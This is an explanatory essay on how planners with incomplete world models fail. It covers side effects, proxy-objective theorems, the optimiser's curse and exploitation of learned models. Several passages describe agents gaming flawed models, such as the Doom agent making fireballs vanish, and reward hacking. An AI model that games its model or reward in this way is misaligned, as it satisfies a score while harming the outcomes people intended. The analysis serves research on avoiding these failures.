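# Planning failures from incomplete world models

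## What does it mean to plan with an incomplete model of the world?

Planning means comparing courses of action by their predicted results and picking the one that looks best. The predictions come from a world model, a representation of the states the world can be in and how actions change them. A chess program's world model is the rules of the game, and a warehouse robot's is its map and its equations of motion. Outside of games, no world model covers everything. When a plan affects or depends on something the model leaves out, the real result differs from the predicted one, and the plan that ranked first may do serious damage. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have worked on versions of this problem since the late 1960s, and philosophers took it up soon after.

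The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated planning with an incomplete model in his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, using a robot called R1. The robot's only task was to look after itself, and its spare battery was on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 found the key, formed a plan to pull the wagon out of the room, and did so before the bomb went off. But the bomb was also on the wagon. R1 had stored that fact, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

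In Dennett's story the designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is working out how many turns the wheels will make, when the bomb explodes. Their next robot, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, adding thousands of items to its list of things to ignore. R1's omission was therefore more than carelessness, because any planner that has to act in time must leave most things out, and it is hard to choose the right ones.

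### The parts of a plan

A computer-controlled garden sprinkler illustrates the basic terms of planning. The computer is the planner. The state is what it tracks: soil moisture, air temperature and the time. Its actions are to water for some number of minutes or not at all. The transition model is its set of predictions about what each action does, for instance that ten minutes of watering raises soil moisture by a certain amount and that a hot afternoon lowers it. The objective is a score, here one point for each day the grass is green. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "if the soil is dry at dawn, water for twenty minutes". The horizon is how far ahead the planner counts points, say a week.

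The standard formal version is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). Over a horizon of H steps, the planner looks for the policy π with the largest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) ]

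The expectation is taken over the futures that the transition rule p generates when π picks the actions. A planner in the real world has only an approximation of p, written p̂, and maximises the same sum computed with p̂. If p̂ is wrong about some action, the sum is wrong too, and the calculation does not reveal the error.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on anything earlier. Leaving a variable out of the state can break this assumption. Suppose a planner controls a sprinkler that draws from a well, but its state doesn't include the well's level. On two mornings the soil, temperature and hour are the same, but the well is full on one and nearly dry on the other. Turning on the sprinkler has different results, and the planner can't tell the mornings apart. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of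 research on the safety of learned world models, calls this state aliasing. It points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that matters for choosing between safe actions. A model can therefore perform well under ordinary conditions even though it lacks a variable the planner needs to avoid a failure.

### Conditions and effects that nobody lists

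Early AI researchers tried to write world models as logical axioms. For each action, they listed the preconditions that must hold for it to work and the consequences that hold afterwards, but both lists turned out to be endless.

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing and checking every precondition of an action. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, give the example of starting a car. Turning the key works only if there is fuel in the tank, the battery is connected, the wiring is intact, and there is no potato in the tailpipe. The potato example comes from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who identified the problem in 1977. Drivers ignore such conditions because they almost always hold, and Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, considers this rational because nobody can verify them all. Even a driver who checks the tailpipe cannot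 be sure that nobody will block it while she walks to the door. Thielscher adds, following McCarthy, that it is often difficult or impossible even to think of every obstacle in advance.

Actions have indirect effects, and it is unreasonable to expect anyone to write all of them down. This is the ramification problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a robot takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard, and the spoon in the cup moves too. Ginsberg and Smith describe a room with two ventilation ducts, one of which has a plant on it. Moving a piece of furniture onto the other duct makes the room stuffy, although the definition of "move" includes nothing about air. The same fact can also be a qualification, a condition that prevents an action from working, in one setting but not in another. Ginsberg and Smith note that a potato may stop a car from starting but probably wouldn't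 stop the space shuttle from launching.

R1 failed on a ramification, an indirect effect of its action. Dennett connects the failure to a shortcut in early planning systems, which assumed that an action changes only what its definition explicitly lists. Without the shortcut, every non-effect has to be stated separately (painting a thing does not move it, moving it does not repaint it), which takes nearly M × N axioms for M actions and N properties. How to avoid writing all these out is the frame problem in its narrow sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges "more-or-less solved". But the solutions only shorten a description and do not supply effects missing from it. Under the shortcut, omitting an effect is worse than making no prediction about it, because the model then falsely predicts that the bomb stays where it was.

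Ginsberg and Smith divide the qualification problem into three difficulties: the model's language may be unable to express some of an action's preconditions, writing them all down may be infeasible, and checking them may take too long. Their method addresses the second and third. They explicitly set aside the first, which is the deepest form of incompleteness because more time and memory cannot fix it. For example, a sprinkler controller with no symbol for the well cannot list "the well is not empty" as a precondition.

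McCarthy made explicit what a planner takes for granted. In the *Missionaries and Cannibals* puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagined a solver who proposes walking to a bridge upstream, since the puzzle does not rule one out, and then objects to the official answer because the boat might leak. He devised circumscription, a formal rule for jumping to conclusions, to exclude such objections. Its results, McCarthy wrote, are conjectures that the listed facts include all the relevant ones. A program might act on such a conjecture at once or first look for further facts that would change the plan. Any planner with a fixed model makes the same conjecture, usually without stating it.

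### Four kinds of gap

A model can fall short in at least four ways. It can lack a variable, such as the level of the well. It can lack an effect of a known action, as R1's did. For example, the controller might track whether the garden path is icy but have no rule that watering on a frosty night can ice the path. It can leave out an actor who will respond, such as a neighbour who draws on the same well and pumps harder once the level begins to fall. Or it can have the right variable with the wrong value, as when the soil drains twice as fast as the settings assume.

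The missing actor needs extra attention because the actor's response depends on the plan. Years of records might show that the neighbour's pumping never varies, but nobody competed for the water in those years, so the records don't show what the neighbour does when somebody starts.

These gaps differ in what the planner can do about them. If the controller holds a range of possible drainage rates, the true rate is a known unknown, a quantity the model includes but whose value is uncertain. The planner can allow for the whole range or measure the rate. If the controller instead holds a single wrong rate, it treats that rate as certain, but someone can still check the figure. A missing variable, effect or actor is an unknown unknown, to which the model assigns no probability. A planner can weigh a one-in-a-thousand chance that the well runs dry against the benefit of greener grass, but it cannot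 weigh an event it does not consider. If every model the planner can consider has the same gap, a condition statisticians call misspecification, more data may not reduce the planner's confidence.

"Unknown" here is relative to the model. The garden's owner and the engineer who wrote the software may both know all about the well. American defence contractors were using the terms by the late 1960s, before Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, made them famous in 2002.

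The economist Frank Knight drew a different distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which the chances can be measured and "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot. For example, an urn might hold 30 red balls and 60 others that are yellow or black in an undisclosed proportion. A bet on red is a risk, with a one in three chance of winning. A bet on yellow involves uncertainty, because the chance lies somewhere between zero and two in three and there is no basis for choosing a figure. The proportion of yellow balls is still a known unknown, because the bettor knows which colours are possible. An unknown unknown would be something the bettor had not considered, such as a wasp in the urn. Knight did not say whether uncertainty requires a complete list of possible events, and later writers have applied his name both when the list is complete and when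 it is not, causing some confusion about a difference that matters a good deal for planning.

### A gap in the model or a gap in the objective

A plan can also go wrong when the model is flawless, if the objective leaves out something people care about. To an observer, this failure looks much like one caused by an incomplete model, and the literature on side effects tends to treat the two together. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones, and classify these side effects by seven properties.

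| Property | Possible values | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car splashes a pedestrian; a car fails to detect a construction worker's hand signal |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Someone can repaint a marked wall; a broken vase stays broken |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that dirties rugs does so constantly in a house full of rugs |
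| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot scratches the wall on one slip in five |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | The robot's sensors may or may not register the scratch |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or not | Birds on the road stop the car; a splashed pedestrian does not |

According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, side effects that leave the task intact are typically hard to identify at design time, plausibly because the task still succeeds and no test fails. They also point out that a robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without having any information that the scratch is undesirable. Better prediction would not help this robot, because the scratch is already in its model but does not count against a plan.

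In their Boston example, by contrast, the objective was sound. Self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles, as their passengers wanted, stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not move. The cars' model did not include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. Developers later added that knowledge, which resolved the problem.

One can tell such cases apart, at least in thought, by adding the missing fact to the model, keeping the objective the same, and seeing whether the plan changes. The plan changes in the seagull case. It would also have changed for R1, since a robot that values its battery would not use a wagon with a bomb on it. The plan stays the same in the case of the scratched wall. Systems can therefore be sorted into four cases by whether the model contains the relevant fact and whether the objective counts it.

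| | The objective counts it | The objective does not count it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model contains it** | No gap of either kind: a car predicts a pedestrian's path and yields | Gap in the objective: a robot registers the scratch on the wall and carries on |
| **The model omits it** | Gap in the model: a car waits for gulls that would have moved | Both gaps: a sprinkler soaks a neighbour's cellar that is in neither its state nor its score |

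The bottom row needs a qualification. The reward is formally a function of states in the model, so it cannot refer directly to something the model lacks. The objective "counts" the gulls' behaviour only in the sense that it counts the car's progress, which that behaviour affects. The cellar does not affect any result that the objective counts, so adding it to the model alone would not change the plan. It must also be added to the score, which is possible only once the model has a variable for it.

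Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe a hypothetical car that drives fast through puddles and splashes people on the pavement. They attribute this to the limited scope of the car's model, which does not account for the undesirability of splashing pedestrians. But undesirability is a matter of value. A car that minimizes only travel time would not slow down even if it could predict exactly where the water would land, so at least its objective is incomplete. Its model may be incomplete too, if it does not represent the splash at all, but the example does not specify this.

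One could defend their description because what people want is a fact about the world, and they list violations of user preferences among the reasons an agent may not know its side effects. They also review work from 2017 in which the agent treats the designer's stated reward as evidence about the reward the designer intended. For such a planner, a missing value is a missing piece of knowledge. Most planners, however, take the objective as given, so better forecasts will not correct a mistake in it.

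The planning horizon complicates the test in a different way. If the well runs dry in the third week but the sprinkler's planner counts points for only one week, adding the well to the model doesn't change the plan. The grass will die even though the model is now complete and the objective is right, because the planner stops counting before the well runs dry.

Wang and colleagues warn against confusing failures of evaluation with failures of prediction. If a hazard is missing from the reward, cost or constraint used to rank plans, they attribute the failure to the evaluation, even if every physical prediction was correct. If the objective includes the hazard but the model underestimates it, the prediction may be at fault. They argue that this distinction keeps people from blaming an inaccurate model when a safety objective is missing, or from assuming that predictions are accurate because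 the objective is complete.

Gaps in the objective and gaps in the model are harder to separate in systems that learn their models, because some learned models keep only what is useful for the task. MuZero, a game-playing system that Wang and colleagues cite, plans with a model that predicts rewards and values but never reconstructs what the system observes. Training of this kind can discard a feature because it has no bearing on reward, though Wang and colleagues note that the feature may still matter for safety. A gap in the objective can therefore cause a gap in the model. If an engineer later adds the missing safety term, the model may no longer contain the information the term needs.

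To tell which gap came first, investigators need records of what the system estimated, which alternatives it predicted, which action it selected and which action it carried out. Wang and colleagues observe that studies of real systems often lack the intermediate records, so the same accident could be explained by an error in the world model, a badly specified objective, or a fault in timing or control.

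## Why does optimisation turn a small omission into a large harm?

Optimisation makes a gap in a world model harmful in two ways, which can occur separately or together. First, a planner that ignores some part of the world will often deplete it as far as possible, because its model includes no harm from doing so. This can happen even when every figure the planner uses is correct. Second, a planner that compares many plans will tend to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Estimation errors alone can cause this, even if the estimates are right on average.

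### The push to extremes

Suppose a planner divides 100 units of water between irrigation and a river to maximise a district's total income. Crops earn 10 times the square root of the water they receive. A fishery on the river earns 80 if the river gets at least 20 units, and nothing otherwise. The planner's model predicts crop income exactly but omits the fishery.

| Water for crops | Water for the river | Income the model predicts | Fishery income | True total income |
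|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 63.2 | 80 | 143.2 |
| 80 | 20 | 89.4 | 80 | 169.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 94.9 | 0 | 94.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Each extra unit of water increases the harvest, and in the model, water left in the river earns nothing, so the planner irrigates with all 100 units. Compared with using 80 units, this adds 10.6 from the crops but loses 80 from the fishery, so true income falls from 169.4 to 100. A planner that chose the split at random would do better, earning about 130.7 on average, because it would leave enough water in the river four times in five.

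The planner never compares the harvest gain of 10.6 with the fishery loss of 80. It would have made the same choice if the last 20 units had added a hundredth as much to the harvest, or if the fishery had been worth 8,000. A small omission can cause a large loss because the size of the loss has no influence on the decision.

The outcome also does not reveal the error, because the planner predicted an income of 100 and the district earns 100. The model is wrong only about the plans that leave the fishery alive. It understates their income by 80, and the planner rejected all of them. Anyone who had checked the accounts under an earlier, gentler plan would have found an unexplained surplus, but people are less likely to investigate a surplus than a shortfall.

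### A theorem about what the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. The result concerns things missing from the objective, so it does not apply directly to the fishery.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes the state of the world by L attributes, each of which people want more of. The attributes share limited resources, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C rises with every attribute. Once C(s) reaches 0, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps improving the proxy until no possible state scores higher.

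Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. This is because if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy, which means the state would not be final.

That need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which the result is bad. It requires that, for every level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this holds if, among other things, the utility each attribute yields per unit of resources falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Given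 compactness, for any level of utility, however low, complete optimisation of the proxy leaves people at or below that level if the minimum of some missing attribute is low enough. This is true whatever algorithm the robot uses and whichever attributes the designer picked, provided at least one is missing.

In any particular case the loss is limited, because the omitted attributes can fall only to their minimum. The theorem therefore does not show that any omission leads to unlimited harm, though it is sometimes read that way. The paper gives the example of a system that recommends content. People care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality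 ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, or about 70% of the best possible.

Much of this also applies to a planner with the right objective and an incomplete model. If the model omits the fishery, predicted income depends only on the crops, and maximising it is the same calculation as maximising a proxy that mentions only crops. The river ends up with its minimum, as the first theorem would predict. But the guarantee doesn't carry over, because the theorem assumes that the robot reaches the best possible state for its proxy, which requires understanding well enough how the world works. A planner with gaps in its model may try something impossible, or may never discover that draining some system would free resources it could use. It is most likely to drain an omitted system when the model represents what that system consumes (here, water) but not what it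 produces.

In one respect, an omission from the world model can be worse than an omission from the objective, because the planner can fail even at its stated goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot at least achieves what its proxy objective mentions. But a planner whose model omits the well that supplies its sprinkler can water the grass so much that the well runs dry and the grass dies.

Optimisation usually helps before it hurts. Moving from 40 to 80 units of irrigation raises both predicted and true income by 26.2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough improvements in the proxy also improve people's lives if the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources and the robot never destroys resources for nothing. This is one argument for optimising less hard. Without the second condition, the robot might give up an enormous amount of an attribute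 missing from the proxy for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the robot off immediately.

### The optimiser's curse

A planner can also go wrong because its estimates contain random errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimate, it will on average be worth less than estimated, even if no individual estimate is biased. A plan can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the error happened to be favourable, and choosing the highest estimate selects for both.

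Suppose every plan is worth 0, and each plan's estimated value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 1.54 on average among 10 plans, and 3.24 among 1,000.

If all the plans are equally good, this overestimate does no harm, because no other choice would have been better. It does harm when there is an alternative whose value the planner knows. Suppose leaving things as they are is worth exactly 1. The last column below gives the chance that at least one worthless plan looks better than that.

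| Number of plans | Average apparent value of the best-looking plan | Chance that it beats a known option worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | Over 99.9% |

So a wider search makes the planner more likely to abandon the better option. But the overestimate grows slowly, rising only to about 4.9 when the search expands from 1,000 plans to a million. With normally distributed errors of a fixed size, the curse alone would rarely produce a wildly wrong forecast.

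The disappointment also shrinks when the plans differ in true value, although less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they explained that an error in their simulation had made the disappointment look too small. With three alternatives whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as originally reported. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.07, and the analyst picks the best alternative 98% of the time.

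### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst states how much plans of this sort typically vary in true value and how accurate the estimates are. If true values have mean m and variance τ², and errors have variance σ², the corrected value of a plan is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

The fraction pulls each estimate towards the mean, more strongly when the estimates are noisier. The corrected value is the average true value of all plans that would have received that estimate, so choosing the plan with the highest corrected value no longer causes disappointment on average. In the example where every plan is worth 0, τ² is 0 and the correction removes all of the apparent 1.54.

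When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change which plan ranks first. Take m = 0 and τ = 1. A novel plan has an estimate of 3 with an error of 2, and a familiar plan has an estimate of 1.5 with an error of 0.5. The corrected values are 0.6 and 1.2, so the familiar plan now ranks first.

All of this depends on knowing σ. If the planner believes that the novel plan's error is 0.5 when it is really 2, it lowers the estimate of 3 only to 2.4 and still chooses the novel plan. The planner can't work out σ from one estimate per plan, because the spread of those estimates gives only the sum τ² + σ². To separate the two terms, it needs repeated measurements or a record of how earlier plans turned out.

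Organisations that run many comparable trials may have such records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that a correction of this kind reduced bias better than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. That is encouraging for repeated, similar decisions, but a planner considering something nobody has tried has no comparable record.

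An omission that all the estimates share is a deeper problem, because the formula treats errors as independent from plan to plan. If every estimate is too high by the same 5 units, their spread is unchanged and can't be used to detect the error. A shared error doesn't affect the choice of plan when the planner adds up income, since the ranking stays the same, but it can when the planner tries to reach a target. Suppose a robot's model always predicts that an object will end up 2 centimetres further right than it does. The planner chooses the push whose predicted endpoint is on the target, and the object stops 2 centimetres to the left of it.

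*What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models* (2026) found errors of this kind in an object-pushing task, where a constant offset accounted for 43–79% of the learned model's error, depending on the object's shape. Subtracting the offset helped planning. But the system could measure the offset only by comparing its predictions with later observations, which is impossible for a variable that neither the model nor the sensors record.

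The correction would not help the fishery either. The planner's estimates of crop income contain no noise, so the correction would leave them unchanged. Even pulling every estimate towards the mean by the same fraction would leave 100 units of irrigation ranked first.

### How the two combine in learned models

A planner that learns its model from data faces both problems. Optimisation pushes it towards extremes, away from the situations in its data, so its estimates become less accurate, and larger errors make the optimiser's curse worse. Suppose it compares 1,000 familiar plans with ten unfamiliar ones, and every plan is truly worth 0. Its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar plans and 3 for unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest-rated familiar plan will appear to be worth 1.62 and the highest-rated unfamiliar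 plan 4.62. The planner will nearly always choose an unfamiliar plan, although these are only about 1% of the candidates.

Recent work on robot planning describes the same process. According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), planners that repeatedly adjust a plan in the direction the model predicts is better end up in states that were rare or absent in training. Prediction errors are large there, and they accumulate as the model predicts further ahead. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds that such errors can matter even if they are rare in the data, because the search keeps returning to action sequences that the errors make look better than they are. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the plan the planner chooses.

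*CriticJEPA* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which a plan's predicted cost equals its true cost minus the model's optimism about it. A search can therefore lower the predicted cost by finding either a better plan or one the model is more optimistic about, and both count as progress. In an experiment on 720 planning situations, the predicted error kept falling as the search ran for up to 90 steps, while optimism nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The extra search mainly improved the plan's predicted score rather than its result when the robot carried it out.

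In the best-known case, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom (*World Models*, 2018). They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play, trained a neural network to predict what would happen next, and then trained the agent entirely inside the network's version of the game. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments it found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Researchers call this model exploitation, which means choosing a policy that does better than another in the model but worse in the real world. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) remark that a learned model's blind spots become, in effect, laws of physics for the agent to exploit.

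Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the learned game was, using a setting called temperature.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

In the top row, the agent scored almost perfectly in the learned game but slightly below random play in the real one. The monsters in the learned game never fired at that temperature, whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have scored well there without searching for a flaw. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because the agent's own movements caused that error. Adding randomness made such tricks unreliable, and at a temperature of 1.15 the agent did better in the real game than in the learned one.

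A recent test does not support the idea that a stronger optimiser always exploits its model more. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) had a simulated robot navigate around hazards using a model learned only from recorded data. The study compared planners that sample tens of thousands of action sequences with a hybrid that refines a sampled plan using the model's gradients, which might be expected to be better at finding the model's errors. For each plan the robot carried out, Younger subtracted the actual return from the return the model had predicted.

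Every planner was optimistic, by between 2.05 and 2.19 when planning ten steps ahead and by between 2.41 and 2.56 at thirty. These errors are large in a task where the hybrid typically earned between 1 and 2.5 per episode. But the hybrid was no more optimistic than the samplers, within the experiment's precision, and Younger found no evidence that it exploited the model more. A purely gradient-based planner, without the sampled start, was the most optimistic at twenty and thirty steps.

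This result supports only limited conclusions. Some of the optimism did not come from search, because Younger deliberately trained the model's estimate of long-run value towards the better outcomes in the data. That training also avoided evaluating actions outside the data, which guards against exploitation. The samplers are strong optimisers too, so Younger compared two kinds of intensive search, whereas *CriticJEPA* compared less search with more. The evidence also covers only two tasks, both with two-dimensional actions, and one trained model per setting. I expect gradients to matter more with many action dimensions, where random sampling covers little of the space, but Younger did not test this.

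The study includes one comparison of less search with more. When one sampler went from 512 to 65,536 candidates per round on the easier task, its return barely changed (0.98 and 0.94), but the share of episodes in which it broke a safety constraint rose from 18% to 26%. On the harder task, the same increase improved returns and had little effect on safety. More search inside a flawed model can evidently help or hurt, even for the same method.

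### When optimisation does no harm

Optimisation is harmless when the model leaves out nothing relevant, and a surprising plan from a complete model is often a good one. The rules of Go are a complete model of the game. When the program AlphaGo played its famous move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, some observers thought the operator had made a mistake, but it turned out to be a brilliant move, as Dharna and colleagues recount.

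An omission is also harmless if the plan doesn't affect the omitted system and the system doesn't affect the plan. If the fishery were on another river, the planner could irrigate with all 100 units and lose nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the corresponding result for objectives. If the attributes missing from the proxy stay constant, and the proxy scores the others as people would, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Some omitted systems benefit from the plan, for example when water draining off the fields feeds a wetland. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about harm excludes such cases by assuming that every attribute uses up resources.

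Even a system that competes for resources may be worth less than what the planner gains by taking them. If a fishery earned 5 and needed 20 units left in the river, a planner that knew about it would still take those units, because they add 10.6 to the harvest.

The planner may also leave some water in the river for reasons unrelated to the fishery. Suppose pumping costs 0.6 per unit of water. Pumping more than about 69 units is then not worth the cost, so the river keeps 31 and the fishery survives, even though the model still omits it. If a better pump lowers the cost to 0.5, the planner goes back to using all 100 units and the fishery is lost, although the omission hasn't changed.

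## How accurate must a model be before its plans can be trusted?

Every learned model is wrong somewhere, so researchers have tried to work out how much error a planner can tolerate. That amount depends on how far ahead the planner plans and where the errors are.

### How errors add up over time

The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It compares two models with the same states and actions. If every transition probability and every reward in one model is close enough to its counterpart in the other, then any policy, including one nobody has tried, will earn close to the same total reward over T steps in both. Kearns and Singh proved the lemma for an algorithm that explores an unknown environment, counts what happens after each action, and has to decide when it has enough data.

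The further ahead a planner looks, the more accurate its model must be. Suppose the sprinkler controller's model predicts that daily watering will keep the grass green forever, earning one point a day, but each day there is actually a 1% chance that the well fails permanently and the grass dies. The model's forecast for the next day is 99% accurate, but its predicted total over a long period is far too high.

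| Days planned | Points predicted | True average | Overestimate | Error allowed by the older bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 100 | 63.4 | 36.6 | 49.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 4,995 |

The overestimate grows faster than the number of days because a failure also forfeits all later points. It is more than 80 times as large for 100 days as for 10.

The last column comes from the usual proof of the lemma, and its final entry is useless, since only 1,000 points are available. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to a form of double counting. The usual proof adds a fresh 1% error every day, even after the two models have nothing left to disagree about. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the two forecasts still overlaps. Let δ be the largest error at any state and action, measured as the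 share of probability that would have to move to turn one model's prediction into the other's. At least (1 − δ)ᵗ of the overlap then survives t steps. If the rewards are right, the error over H steps is at most

H − [1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ] / δ

With δ = 0.01, this gives exactly the overestimates in the table, so improving the bound requires knowing more about the model than the value of δ.

A planner chooses a policy by comparing the values its model predicts. The model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the chosen one, each by as much as the bound allows. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by up to twice the bound. With δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.9 points over 10 days and 73 points over 100 days. Most plans would lose far less, but knowing δ alone is not enough to rule out a loss that large.

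### When a model ranks two plans the wrong way round

A planner can have the scores wrong and still choose well, provided the ranking is right. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer, Abel and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore base their formal definition of model exploitation on ranking. Write J(π) for the value of policy π in the real world and Ĵ(π) for its value in the model. The model is exploitable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, π and π′, for which

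J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Their main theorem is that exploitability is almost unavoidable. Any two models are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, unless either model is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two models are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy together with every sufficiently small variation on it. For example, the set might include the policy of watering dry soil with probability 0.9 and damp soil with probability 0.3, along with the policies for all nearby pairs of probabilities.

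The proof considers small changes to these probabilities. The gradient of a policy's value lists how much the value rises per unit increase in each probability. Suppose the model's gradient is 1.0 for the dry-soil probability and 0.5 for the damp-soil probability, while the true figures are 1.0 and 0.4. If the planner lowers the first probability by 0.045 and raises the second by 0.1, the model predicts a gain of 0.005, but the real result is a loss of 0.005, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair. A step like this exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions, however slight the difference.

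In the remaining case, the gradients point the same way at every policy in the open subset. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the models then rank all policies alike. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the dial settings, and for such functions, agreement throughout a small region extends to the whole space. The models would therefore be equivalent, which the theorem excludes.

The theorem still applies if we restrict the set to policies within any fixed distance of the best, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. But it proves only that a reversed pair exists. The reversal may be as tiny as the one above, and the same policy may rank first in both models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues think small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often planners come to harm.

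### How this differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking is the corresponding failure for objectives, in which one policy scores higher than another on the stated reward but lower on the intended one. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that it too is unavoidable on policy sets containing an open subset. Their proof does not carry over to models. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so doubling every reward doubles the value, and reversing every sign reverses the ranking of policies. Transition probabilities, however, cannot be negative, must add up to 1, and affect the value in a more complicated way. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore needed a more general argument, which yields the 2022 theorem as a special case.

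They also show that the two failures, though they can look alike from outside, are related in only one direction. Whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward reverses the same ranking in the real environment, but some wrong rewards have effects that no wrong model can produce. Suppose the reward depends only on which action the agent takes, and every policy being compared ignores the state, for example by always taking the same action. Each policy's value is then the same in every world model, so no error in the model can reproduce the effect of an error in the reward.

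Rewards and models also differ when the planner chooses from a finite list of policies. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues showed that, apart from some degenerate cases, there is always an imperfect substitute that reverses no pair on the list. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the same is not guaranteed for models. In their counterexample, one policy earns the reward at every step, one never earns it, and one earns it in only one of two states. Every possible model ranks these three policies in the same order, so no imperfect substitute exists, but a planner with this list would choose correctly using any model. Which finite lists are safe in general remains an open question.

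### The safe horizon

Since small reversals are unavoidable, Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask when large ones can be ruled out. They call a model ε-exploitable if one policy can beat another by more than ε in reality but lose to it by more than ε in the model. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so ε = 1 is the maximum reward for one step.

They also use a discount factor γ instead of a fixed number of steps. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, so distant rewards matter less, and the planner's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ). A discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100. The model is never ε-exploitable, on any set of policies, if the effective horizon is no longer than

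H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

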